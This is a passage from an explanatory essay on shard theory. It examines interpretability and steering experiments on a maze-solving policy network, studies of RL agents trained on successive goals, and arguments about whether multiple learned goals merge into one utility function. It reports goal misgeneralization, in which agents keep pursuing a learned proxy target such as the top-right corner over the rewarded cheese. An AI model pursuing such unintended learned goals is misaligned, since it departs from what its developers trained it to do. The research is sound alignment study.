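| All but cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| All but decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| All but decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

With all three, the error rate falls from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the mouse draws each move at random from the network's probabilities, so it won't always do the same thing in the same maze.

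Mini and colleagues infer that the network pursues different goals depending on the maze, rather than picking one at random. The figures rule out random choice, but any agent with a stable rule is predictable, even one with a single goal. The prediction accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for their inference than which distances matter.

The distance from the cheese to the top-right corner has by far the largest effect on whether the mouse goes for the cheese. An earlier essay by Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023), also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives two examples. In one maze, the mouse detours four squares for cheese on its way to the corner. In another, where the cheese is further from the corner, it won't detour two. Shard theory can easily explain this. Reward in training strengthened cheese-seeking only near the top right, so the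 cheese-shard should be most active there.

### Why straight-line distance matters

A rival explanation is that the mouse compares two prizes and prefers the one it can reach sooner. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, a prize worth v that is d steps away has a present value of v·γ^d.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cheese is worth 6 to the mouse, the corner is worth 10, and γ is 0.95. If the cheese is 10 steps away and the corner is 20, both have a present value of about 3.6 and the mouse is indifferent. Now suppose the walls are rearranged so that the cheese is two squares away in a straight line, behind a wall, but the path to it still takes 10 steps. The present values stay the same, because the mouse still has to walk around the wall. An agent of this kind should respond to path length and ignore straight-line distance.

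The regression suggests that the network responds to straight-line distance after allowing for path length. Turner had proposed testing for this before the project began, on the basis of shard theory. In training, when the mouse was about to reach the cheese, the two were usually close together in the picture, so visual closeness could have become one of the cues that activate cheese-seeking.

However, the evidence for this effect is rather thin. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, including it did not help in some of the regressions. In the paper's regression on six measurements, its coefficient is positive (0.523), the opposite of the expected sign, although the text lists it among those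 whose sign never changed. This may be an error in the table. Across 13 of the 15 networks, the effect has the expected sign in nine, is zero in three and is reversed in one, while path length has the expected sign in all 13. Mini and colleagues say they are more cautious about straight-line distance than about path length.

The effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner is a better argument against simple discounting. Because the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square. If the cheese stays 10 steps from the decision square but is further from the corner, the corner must also be further from the decision square. A discounting mouse should then be less drawn to the corner and go to the cheese more often. Instead, the network goes to the cheese less often, and the effect has the same sign in all 13 networks. The argument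 is only approximate, because the regression measured the distance from cheese to corner in a straight line, but this effect is much larger than the other two.

Even so, a single utility function could fit this behaviour if the mouse valued cheese more the closer the cheese was to the corner. This takes only one extra term, though it sounds contrived. As with the agent in the corridor, we can't tell from the choices alone whether the network computes one such value or has two influences that vary with the situation.

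### Maps of the cheese inside the network

For this reason the team also examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the picture, which makes 32,768 activations in all. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found 11 channels of this kind by eye.

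To check that these channels affect what the mouse does, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a second maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

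In 200 mazes, swapping in channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% indicates that they also carry something else.

A second measure gives a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. Turner had expected a larger gap between the first two figures. One likely reason is that the average includes many corridor squares, where the mouse has little to decide, so a large change at one fork barely affects the average.

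### Moving the mouse with one number

If channel 55 encodes the position of the cheese, writing a false position into it should redirect the mouse. The researchers set one of 32,768 activations, located in this channel, to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese.

The control is partial, working well for places near the route to the top right and less well further away. In a comment on the essay, Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%.

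To measure this more carefully, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and aimed the edit at every free square in turn. For each target, they took the probabilities of the correct moves on the direct path and calculated their geometric mean, an average for numbers that are multiplied together. In 13-by-13 mazes, the mean score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are averages per step. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, and 0.695 means 2.6%. The mouse can recover from a wrong move, so its chance of eventually reaching the target is higher.

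Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. But real cheese didn't attract the mouse to every square either, and the edits failed on much the same squares as real cheese did. When the researchers swapped in channels from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse often still went to the corner.

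One reader of the essay asked why the team regarded channel 55 as part of a motivation, when it might only hold the network's belief about where the cheese is. The objection seems fair, since someone who tells you that the bakery has moved across the street can get you to cross the street without changing your desire for bread. A team member replied that different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, has an effect only in certain parts of the maze. Turner added that a motivation has to consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations individually, and that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the mouse to the cheese.

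Turner is probably right that researchers shouldn't expect to find an extra ingredient called "wanting". But the reader's distinction still matters for the comparison with a single goal, because an agent with one goal also needs to know where its target is, and a false position would redirect it in the same way. The edits show that the network represents a target and acts on that representation, which meets the looser internal definition of a goal. Cheese-seeking could still share its machinery with whatever takes the mouse to the corner.

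### Adding and subtracting a goal

The team's other method comes closer to testing for separate machinery. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Turner and colleagues explain this with a toy network with two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the difference is (1, 1). In the real network the difference is a list of 32,768 numbers, which they call the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

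At the starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations the network would have had without cheese. This isn't guaranteed elsewhere, because the vector stays the same as the mouse moves. Still, in 100 mazes, subtracting it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the effect isn't due to disruption alone.

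Adding the cheese vector did nothing. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese in a particular place. Subtracting it would then stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would only signal cheese that the network could already detect. Two findings support this. A vector made in one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. And in many mazes, subtracting the vector leads to the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture. In a few mazes it doesn't, so a failure to detect the cheese can't be the whole explanation.

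For the other goal, Turner created a top-right vector by opening a path to a higher square at the far top right of a maze, then subtracting the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner, even in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in others, though vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to the middle of a large one. At ten times the normal strength, the mouse's behaviour was still roughly sensible, but at twenty it broke down. Subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner, and Turner didn't know why.

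Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time made the mouse ignore the cheese and go further into the corner. Neither change seemed to weaken the other's effect.

If the two goals are separate, researchers should be able to weaken either one alone. They can weaken the cheese goal with the cheese vector, but the top-right vector fails to weaken the corner goal. The cheese result is also limited evidence for separate goals, because a mouse with a single goal might go to the corner when it can't see any cheese, if cheese has always been there.

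### The search for a corner circuit

Mini and colleagues claim to have identified circuits for only one of the network's goals, the cheese. They found no circuit for the corner, and no channel that does for the corner what channel 55 does for the cheese. The top-right vector is at best indirect evidence of a corner goal. It comes from a change to the walls, so it may represent an open path to the corner rather than a tendency to go there.

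The second goal may not be to reach the corner. Turner and colleagues had expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and at first they treated mazes where the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake and that the network's goals were richer than those two.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network chooses an action. Some channels seem to represent directions. When the activations of channel 121 add up to more than 30, the mouse nearly always goes up, which is almost always the way to the cheese if the cheese is in the training block. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time but usually misses the cheese. Channel 73 does the same for going right. When it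 was highly active at a decision square and the cheese was outside the block, right led to the cheese about a third of the time and to the corner about two-thirds of the time.

To check that channel 121 affects behaviour, the student set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but is weak evidence about goals. Removing an upward push is bound to help when the cheese is at the bottom, and the student didn't report whether the mouse finds the cheese less often when it is at the top.

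The direction channels complicate the idea of two shards making separate bids. By this stage in the network, the same channel can push the mouse towards the cheese in one maze and towards the corner in another, so weakening it would weaken both pulls. Any separation between the two goals would have to come earlier. The student guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and that training ended before the older habit had disappeared.

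### Several goals, or one goal and poor eyesight

Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only a short distance across the picture, and the layers that combine information from the whole maze come at the end. So at the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, a piece of cheese in one corner of the picture can affect only the activations near that corner.

This suggests another explanation for the results. Perhaps the mouse wants only cheese, uses what it sees well when cheese is nearby, and otherwise goes where cheese used to be. Information spreads across the picture regardless of walls, so straight-line distance would matter as well as path length. Hiding the cheese would send the mouse to the corner, as subtracting the cheese vector does.

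Difficulty detecting distant cheese can't easily explain why the distance between the cheese and the corner matters so much. If that were the mouse's only problem, cheese two squares from its path should attract it equally anywhere in the maze. One reader of the essay found this effect surprising because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. Turner replied that, by this reasoning, it would be equally surprising that the mouse goes to the top right at all. The network evidently has some way to distinguish locations in the maze.

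That leaves a subtler version, in which the network detects cheese everywhere but has learned to act on it only in the region where it was trained to. This is hard to distinguish from a cheese-shard that is weak outside the region, because both would lead to the same choices, even though one description is about skill and the other about motivation. Shah and colleagues' test of capability, whether a network could learn the task quickly with a little tuning, might help to separate them. Turner's team had asked readers to predict whether less than 10% of the original training would be enough to make the network seek only cheese, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

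A comment on the essay argues that the network also counts against the idea that training selects for goals that maximise reward. Going to the top-right corner wouldn't have maximised reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese when it got there. So the network must have learned at least one goal that didn't maximise reward by itself. This is a good argument against the view that each part of an agent should maximise reward on its own. It is less of a problem for the more common view that training selects whole policies. The whole policy earned nearly all the available reward, and "go to the top right, then look for cheese" is a good plan for an agent with one goal.

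On balance, the experiments support the modest form of shard theory. At least two influences within the network affect where the mouse goes, and their strength depends on the situation. The cheese has the most influence in situations like those where the network was rewarded for reaching it. The stronger claim, that each goal has its own separable circuit, is supported only for the cheese, and even there the edits may be changing what the network perceives rather than its goal.

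### The predictions made in advance

Shard theory's early successes were mostly retrodictions, so it matters what its supporters predicted before they saw the results. Turner's team wrote down private predictions throughout the project. Before publishing any results, Turner also posted a questionnaire for other people, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), and promised to publish the team's own answers in a retrospective. That retrospective doesn't seem to have appeared, so readers can't properly score the team's predictions.

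A few predictions came out piecemeal:

- The team predicted that straight-line distance would matter, and cited this as a success for shard theory. It turned out to be the least secure of the three effects.
- They expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner. The first regression suggested the opposite, and the team later put this down to a statistical artefact.
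- Turner gave a 30% chance that his first attempt at a top-right vector would work, and it did.
- He gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work on at least 7 of the 14 sister networks. It worked on 12 and gave an ambiguous result on another. The last was the network that never sought cheese in the first place.

Turner didn't write down a prediction before trying the most famous experiment, the edit to channel 55. The last two predictions on the list are more about how easily researchers can steer a network than about shards, and someone who believed the network had a single goal could have made them too.

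The readers' answers give some idea of how surprising the results were. Four people estimated the chance that the network would have a single objective that it planned towards. Three said 10% or less, and one said 80%. Two of those three thought the network was more likely to have "something else weirder" than several goals active in different contexts. So shard theory's prediction wasn't the consensus, but most of the four also doubted its main rival. The readers were a small group of volunteers, and at least one had already talked to the team about its results.

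Another reader was 75% confident that the team couldn't easily send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time, even by editing up to 10% of the activations. By Turner's rough estimates, this prediction was correct for the bottom right but not for the top left.

### Learned plans in Sokoban

The maze network has no memory, and Turner has doubted that a network of its kind could easily carry out a search. Its design may therefore partly explain why it is drawn to two places. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a useful comparison because its network is recurrent. It keeps internal activations from one step to the next, so it can continue working on a plan.

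Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same general type in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*. The network solved more levels when they gave it extra computing steps before its first move. It had also learned to pace in circles on difficult levels, which gave it extra computing time. Like Bush and colleagues, they could read the network's plans from its activations and change those plans.

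In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network builds its plans. Certain channels map future moves, and a high value at a square means a box there will go in that channel's direction. The network extends planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace it.

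These maps look a little like channel 55, which marks where something is now, but they hold a route that the network has computed and can revise. A larger maze network with memory might therefore have searched for the cheese much more consistently. But Sokoban rewards only one kind of outcome, so a test comparable to the maze study would need a planning network whose training left it with two different targets to choose between.

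### Separating behaviours on purpose

Developers could also try to make an agent's goals separable from the start. Cloud and colleagues (2024), a group that included Turner, proposed a way of doing this in *Gradient Routing*. Normally, every training example can change every weight in a network. In gradient routing, the developer decides which weights each kind of example may change:

θ ← θ + α · m · g

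Here g is the usual update direction for the example, and m is a mask with one entry for each weight. An entry is 1 if the example may change that weight, 0 if it may not, and between 0 and 1 if it may change it partially. If examples about cheese can change only one part of the network, and examples about the corner can change only another part, each part should learn to handle its own subject. The developer can then switch off either part.

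Cloud and colleagues used this method on language models to confine a capability to one region of the network and then remove it. They also trained a reinforcement learning agent with separate modules for two kinds of behaviour, and steered it afterwards by choosing which module to use. The separation still worked when they could label only some of the training examples.

The masks created this separation, so it is not evidence that goals separate by themselves during ordinary training. But the method could produce a network whose goals researchers already know to be separate, which the maze study lacked. If subtracting a top-right vector also had no effect in that network, the problem would probably be the vector, and its failure in the original maze network would be weaker evidence against a separate corner goal.

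## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

Turner's team studied a network that other researchers had already trained, so they could look for several goals inside it but could do little to vary how it had acquired them. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained nearly 300 small agents, each with its own known history of rewards, and recorded which objects each one went for afterwards. If an agent learns to reach one object and then trains on another, its later choices show whether the old goal survives and whether goals learned separately lead to consistent behaviour.

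### The training and the tests

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid with walls in random places and one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent sees the maze as a picture. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 on each step that doesn't reach it. An episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps. The agent and the object start in random squares, so the agent can't learn to head for a particular place, as the cheese-seeking mouse did.

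The 12 goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps of PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each fill one colour channel of the picture, so blue goals would have added no new information.

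This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, and the main analysis covers these 108. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that sometimes contained a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. The total is 298 agents.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent ran through 100 mazes for each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. The 108 agents in the main analysis had seen only one object at a time during training, so they had not been trained to choose between two.

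### Old preferences and new ones

Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score for each agent, like the ratings of chess players, with zero as the score for reaching no object. They measured how much an agent favoured a feature, such as redness, by averaging the agent's scores for all the objects that had it.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. Diamonds had less influence than crosses, and the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things, with only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls are also black.

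Brown and Young connect the preference for shape with earlier findings about convolutional networks. But Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow diagonal line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line, preferring colour to shape. Which feature an agent prefers seems to depend on how its network processes the particular objects, so it would be unsafe to assume that agents generally prefer shape.

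Training on one shape could also make an agent more or less drawn to another shape that it had never been rewarded for. In the model that Brown and Young later fitted to the data, diamonds and filled circles were similar, which is unsurprising given that each object is only 16 pixels across.

Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross went for crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Across all the agents, Brown and Young compared those whose first goal had a given feature with those trained identically except for that feature. The feature scored much higher when it had been part of the first goal.

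The agents' pull towards blue diamonds persisted, like the pull towards red objects in the corridor example, but in a real network and after a second stage as long as the first. As in that example, the result is evidence against a new goal overwriting the old one, but not against a single utility function that values both. The agents also had no reason to unlearn the old goal, because no blue diamonds appeared in the second stage and so pursuing one never reduced their reward.

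When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's attraction to that feature grew stronger, while its attraction to the new feature stayed weak. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red, but it was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because it could already find the cross by going to the red object. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some cases where the new goal had a familiar feature it never dropped, which fits this explanation.

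Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

Blocking makes the order of training matter. When the two goals shared a feature, agents were often much less attracted to crosses if they were trained on the cross second rather than first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

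### Predicting preferences from an agent's history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without access to the network. Like Trait Selection Decomposition, it tracks tendencies in behaviour rather than individual weights.

The model replaces an agent's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

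v = φ · S w

where φ marks which colour and shape the object has. S is a table of numbers, called the saliency matrix, that controls how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to another. If the object is alone in the maze, the chance that the agent reaches it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

The model then simulates training. It adjusts w in small steps so as to raise P plus a bonus for unpredictability, τ·h(P), where h is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is. Working out the gradient shows that each step changes w by an amount proportional to

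(1 − τv) · P(1 − P)

in a direction set by the goal's features. The factor P(1 − P) is the one that governed how quickly a motive spreads in the two-option formula. The factor (1 − τv) stops the process when v reaches 1/τ, so training raises the goal's value to a fixed level and no further. For the second stage, the model starts from the w that the first stage produced.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this produces the effects in the data. Suppose an object's value has to reach 3, every feature starts at 0, and there is no spillover. Colours and diamonds gain value at the same speed, and crosses gain it twice as fast. An agent trained on a red cross ends up with 1 point for red and 2 for cross. An agent trained on a red diamond ends up with 1.5 points for each feature. If that second agent then trains on a red cross, red is already worth 1.5, so red and cross share only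 the remaining 1.5 points.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Training on a red cross doesn't change the values for blue and diamond in the second row. In the third row, the value for red has increased, and the value for the cross is half what it would have been without the earlier training. Reversing the training order, as in the last row, makes crosses worth more than diamonds. The order makes no difference if the goals share no features.

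When the maze contains a distractor, each step also lowers the value of the distractor's features, in proportion to how often the agent goes to it. The model therefore predicts that an old preference would fade if it kept leading the agent to the wrong object.

Brown and Young adjusted S, τ and the starting value of w until the predictions matched the agents' choices as closely as possible. That means fitting 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share. They compared the result with simpler models, using a measure of error that is 0 for perfect predictions:

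| Model | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Only the last stage counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| No spillover between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Both stages count, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |

The second row is the clearest evidence that old goals persist, because a model that leaves out the first stage does much worse than one that includes it. The evidence that order matters is weaker. Across all agents, ignoring order hardly increases the error, and Brown and Young conclude that it accounts for only a small part of the variation. The last column is a better test, because the full model and the one that ignores order are the same for agents with only one stage, so any difference must come from how they handle the second stage. In that column, the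 full model has a modest advantage.

In 87.71% of pairings, excluding near-ties, the full model picks the object that the agent reached more often. The figure falls to 79.03% if runs in which the agent reached neither object are also excluded, probably because some pairings then depend on only a few runs.

These results bear on two of the bolder claims Chan attributed to shard theory. Training order, which is supposed to matter far more than architecture, had a small effect overall, while the features the network learned most easily had a large one. But Brown and Young tested only one architecture, so they can't say how much difference another would have made. The model's success gives some support to the claim that designers could reliably shape an agent's values, at least for preferences among coloured shapes.

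The evidence comes from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with no more than two stages of training. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they can't separate the effect of a history from chance, though patterns that recur across dozens of histories are unlikely to be due to chance. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, so it wouldn't fit an agent that liked only red crosses.

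### One score for every object

Agents that had never met two objects at once might have chosen between them erratically. Brown and Young tested for a kind of consistency called Boltzmann rationality. An agent is Boltzmann-rational if every object has a single score, s, and the chance that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

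This restricts the choices an agent can make among three objects, because the odds have to multiply. If the agent prefers A to B by 3 to 1 (75% of the time) and B to C by 2 to 1 (67%), it must prefer A to C by 6 to 1 (86%). Scores couldn't describe an agent that chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time.

For each agent, the researchers worked out scores from three-quarters of the 276 pairings. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairings. If an agent's preference in each pairing were unrelated to its preferences in the others, the scores would have been right about 50% of the time.

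The figure slightly overstates the agents' coherence because it leaves out pairings in which the two objects were within 10 percentage points of each other, where predictions are hardest. It also tests only the direction of each preference, so an agent that chose A over C 60% of the time in the example above would pass even though its odds are wrong. A stricter measure in the paper compares the predicted and observed probabilities, which differ by about 9 percentage points on average. The agents were roughly coherent by this measure too.

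The scores could describe an agent with one goal, since a score for every object is a utility function over objects, or an agent with several separate influences whose effects add up. For example, if redness adds 1 point and the cross shape adds 2, a red cross scores 3, and the agent's choices will be consistent whether or not anything in the network computes the total. Additive scores of this kind, fitted to each agent separately, achieve about 88% of the improvement over random guessing achieved by choosing each object's score freely.

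The test also averages out the context-dependence that shard theory predicts, because Brown and Young pooled each pair's choices over 100 mazes. Suppose an agent chooses the red object 95% of the time in mazes where it starts nearby and 35% of the time in the others. If the two kinds of maze are equally common, the pooled figure is 65%, which a single score can fit. The corridor agent, whose preference depended on distance, could pass the test for this reason.

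A better test would give each goal its own irrelevant cue, like the blue walls in the corridor example, and reward the goal only in mazes with that cue. Brown and Young's mazes had no such cues, so their results show that learned preferences persist, but not that they are stronger in the contexts where the agents acquired them.

### Policies that develop in stages

Brown and Young changed the goal between stages, but an agent's goal can also change while the reward stays the same. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a simple grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest.

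The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. It went straight to the cheese only in the third stage.

Their explanation is that learning trades performance against simplicity. For an idealised learner that has seen n episodes, they prove that the preferred policy is roughly the one with the lowest value of

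n · G + λ · log n

where G is the policy's average regret and λ measures its complexity. More precisely, λ reflects how many settings of the weights near the current one would do about as well, and it is lower when there are many. Early on, the complexity term can outweigh the regret. Later the regret dominates, because n grows much faster than log n.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crude policy has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 10, and a perfect one has a regret of 0 and a complexity of 50. The idealised learner should then switch to the perfect policy after about 3,200 episodes. In the real agent, regret fell sharply between stages, and estimates of complexity rose at the same points. The proof covers the idealised learner, and how closely ordinary training resembles it is still an open question.

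The sequence supports the guess that the cheese-seeking network learned to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese. It also suggests that an agent with two apparent goals may just be one whose training stopped early. In its second stage, Elliott's agent tended to head for the corner but would collect cheese along the way, much like the mouse in the larger mazes. With more training, its behaviour no longer showed a preference for the corner. Going to the corner reduced its reward whenever the cheese was elsewhere, whereas Brown and Young's agents lost no reward by keeping an old preference.

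In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied the inside of the network over the same three stages by estimating how much the complexity of each part would change if a given starting position became slightly more common. In the first two stages, the network responded mainly to positions from which the cheese lay up or to the left. Other positions began to matter as the agent moved into the third stage. The positions then formed two clusters, which later merged.

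The clusters are groups of starting positions, so their merging isn't evidence that two goals had merged. But the network kept getting simpler while its behaviour hardly changed, and the finished network still held traces of when it had passed from one stage to the next. Two agents that behave alike can therefore differ inside because of how they were trained, which is another reason not to infer a single internal goal from coherent choices.

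### Would planning turn many goals into one?

Many people expect a capable agent's conflicting goals to merge into one utility function. Some of them accept shard theory's account of how the goals begin, and start their argument from the fact that people can change their behaviour faster than a slow build-up of rewards seems to allow. Someone who reads a convincing argument against eating meat may stop the same day, although the habit is decades old and any shard for avoiding meat must be new and weak.

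On this view, an agent that can plan and reflect develops a planner that represents the agent's other motives and looks for plans that satisfy them all as well as possible. The planner has to compare the motives on a common scale and extend them to situations where they have never been active. The result would be close to a utility function that the agent has built from its shards.

The second step leaves a lot undecided. Someone who grew up having to finish everything on their plate could, on reflection, treat the habit as a commitment not to waste food, or as a leftover from childhood that they would like to lose. Both are reasonable, and they lead to different values. So even if reflection produces a single utility function, knowing an agent's shards wouldn't be enough to predict it.

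Pope told Filan that he used to expect shards to make every trade that would benefit them all, along with every useful insurance contract. He now thinks this would take too much computation. A shard's influence depends on context, so a fair bargain would have to weigh each shard by the contexts the agent will meet. The agent would need to predict those contexts, and if it predicted them wrongly, it would give some shards too much weight. It would also need to consult its shards about possible situations, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of cues. Twenty cues that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

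Pope's other reason is that the learned judgements behind our values are too crude to maximise. He compares them to a classifier trained to recognise positive language from 200 examples. The classifier can usefully steer a language model's writing, but the text that scores highest would probably be nonsense. People likewise don't want brain surgery that would convince them everything is going well, although it would satisfy whatever in the brain makes that judgement. Pope therefore thinks of human values as "negotiated coalitions" rather than a single final objective.

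The argument about computation is persuasive against a complete merger, but it doesn't rule out a partial one. An agent could settle the few conflicts that come up every day and leave the rest unsettled, and an agent with more computing power could settle more of them. Filan also pressed Pope on whether simple influences, combined in complicated enough ways, could behave like a utility maximiser. Pope mainly answered that the utility function would be extremely complicated, nothing like a desire for money. That may be true, but the agent would still have a single utility function.

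### Committees that don't merge

Another argument for merging, which doesn't depend on how minds work, is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out by its own standards, so anything that improves the agent should tend to make it consistent. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with.

In 2019 John Wentworth argued that this shows less than people think, because preferences can be free of such circles and still be incomplete. For some pairs of options, an agent with incomplete preferences keeps whichever it has. A committee in which every member has a veto behaves like this. Wentworth concluded that a committee of agents with different utility functions is a natural alternative to an agent with one, an idea that resembles shard theory's picture of competing influences.

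Four years later he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would do better by agreeing to complete their preferences. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and can swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to Lorell | Value to Wentworth |
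|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about how anchovy compares with each, so the pair has no preference in either case. We can't treat "no preference" as a tie. If mushroom tied with anchovy and anchovy tied with pepperoni, mushroom would have to tie with pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni.

In a simplified version added here, Lorell and Wentworth face one of two equally likely situations. In one, they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. In the other, they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes, they refuse both swaps, so Lorell's average is 2 and Wentworth's is 1.5. If each gives up one veto in advance, they accept both swaps, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

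Under the contract, the pair in effect ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so it now acts like one agent with complete preferences. In less simple cases, each member gives up a veto with a certain probability, chosen so that neither loses on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a committee equivalent to a single utility maximiser cannot gain from such contracts.

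They list several weaknesses in the argument. The members ignore the future when they vote on a swap but consider it when they sign the contract. The members must also agree on how likely each offer is, and an option's value may change as they learn more.

A more basic objection is that an agent can avoid these losses and keep its incomplete preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy when a better one is available, although he notes that people often cite theorems as showing this. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule for choosing with incomplete preferences and proves that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Roughly, the agent compares whole plans, rules out any plan that is worse than another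 available one, and picks freely among the rest.

The pizza example shows how this can work. The pair has four possible plans:

| Plan | Lorell's average | Wentworth's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |

Refusing both swaps is worse for both members than accepting both, so Petersen's rule excludes it. The other three plans remain, and neither member's first choice is better for the other, so the pair has avoided the loss without ranking every plan.

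An agent like this might still gradually develop complete preferences, as each choice commits it a little further. Petersen proves limits on this for agents that don't know in advance what choices they will face. Their preferences don't become any more complete unless new options appear, and even then there is a permanent limit to how complete they can become, however many choices the agents make.

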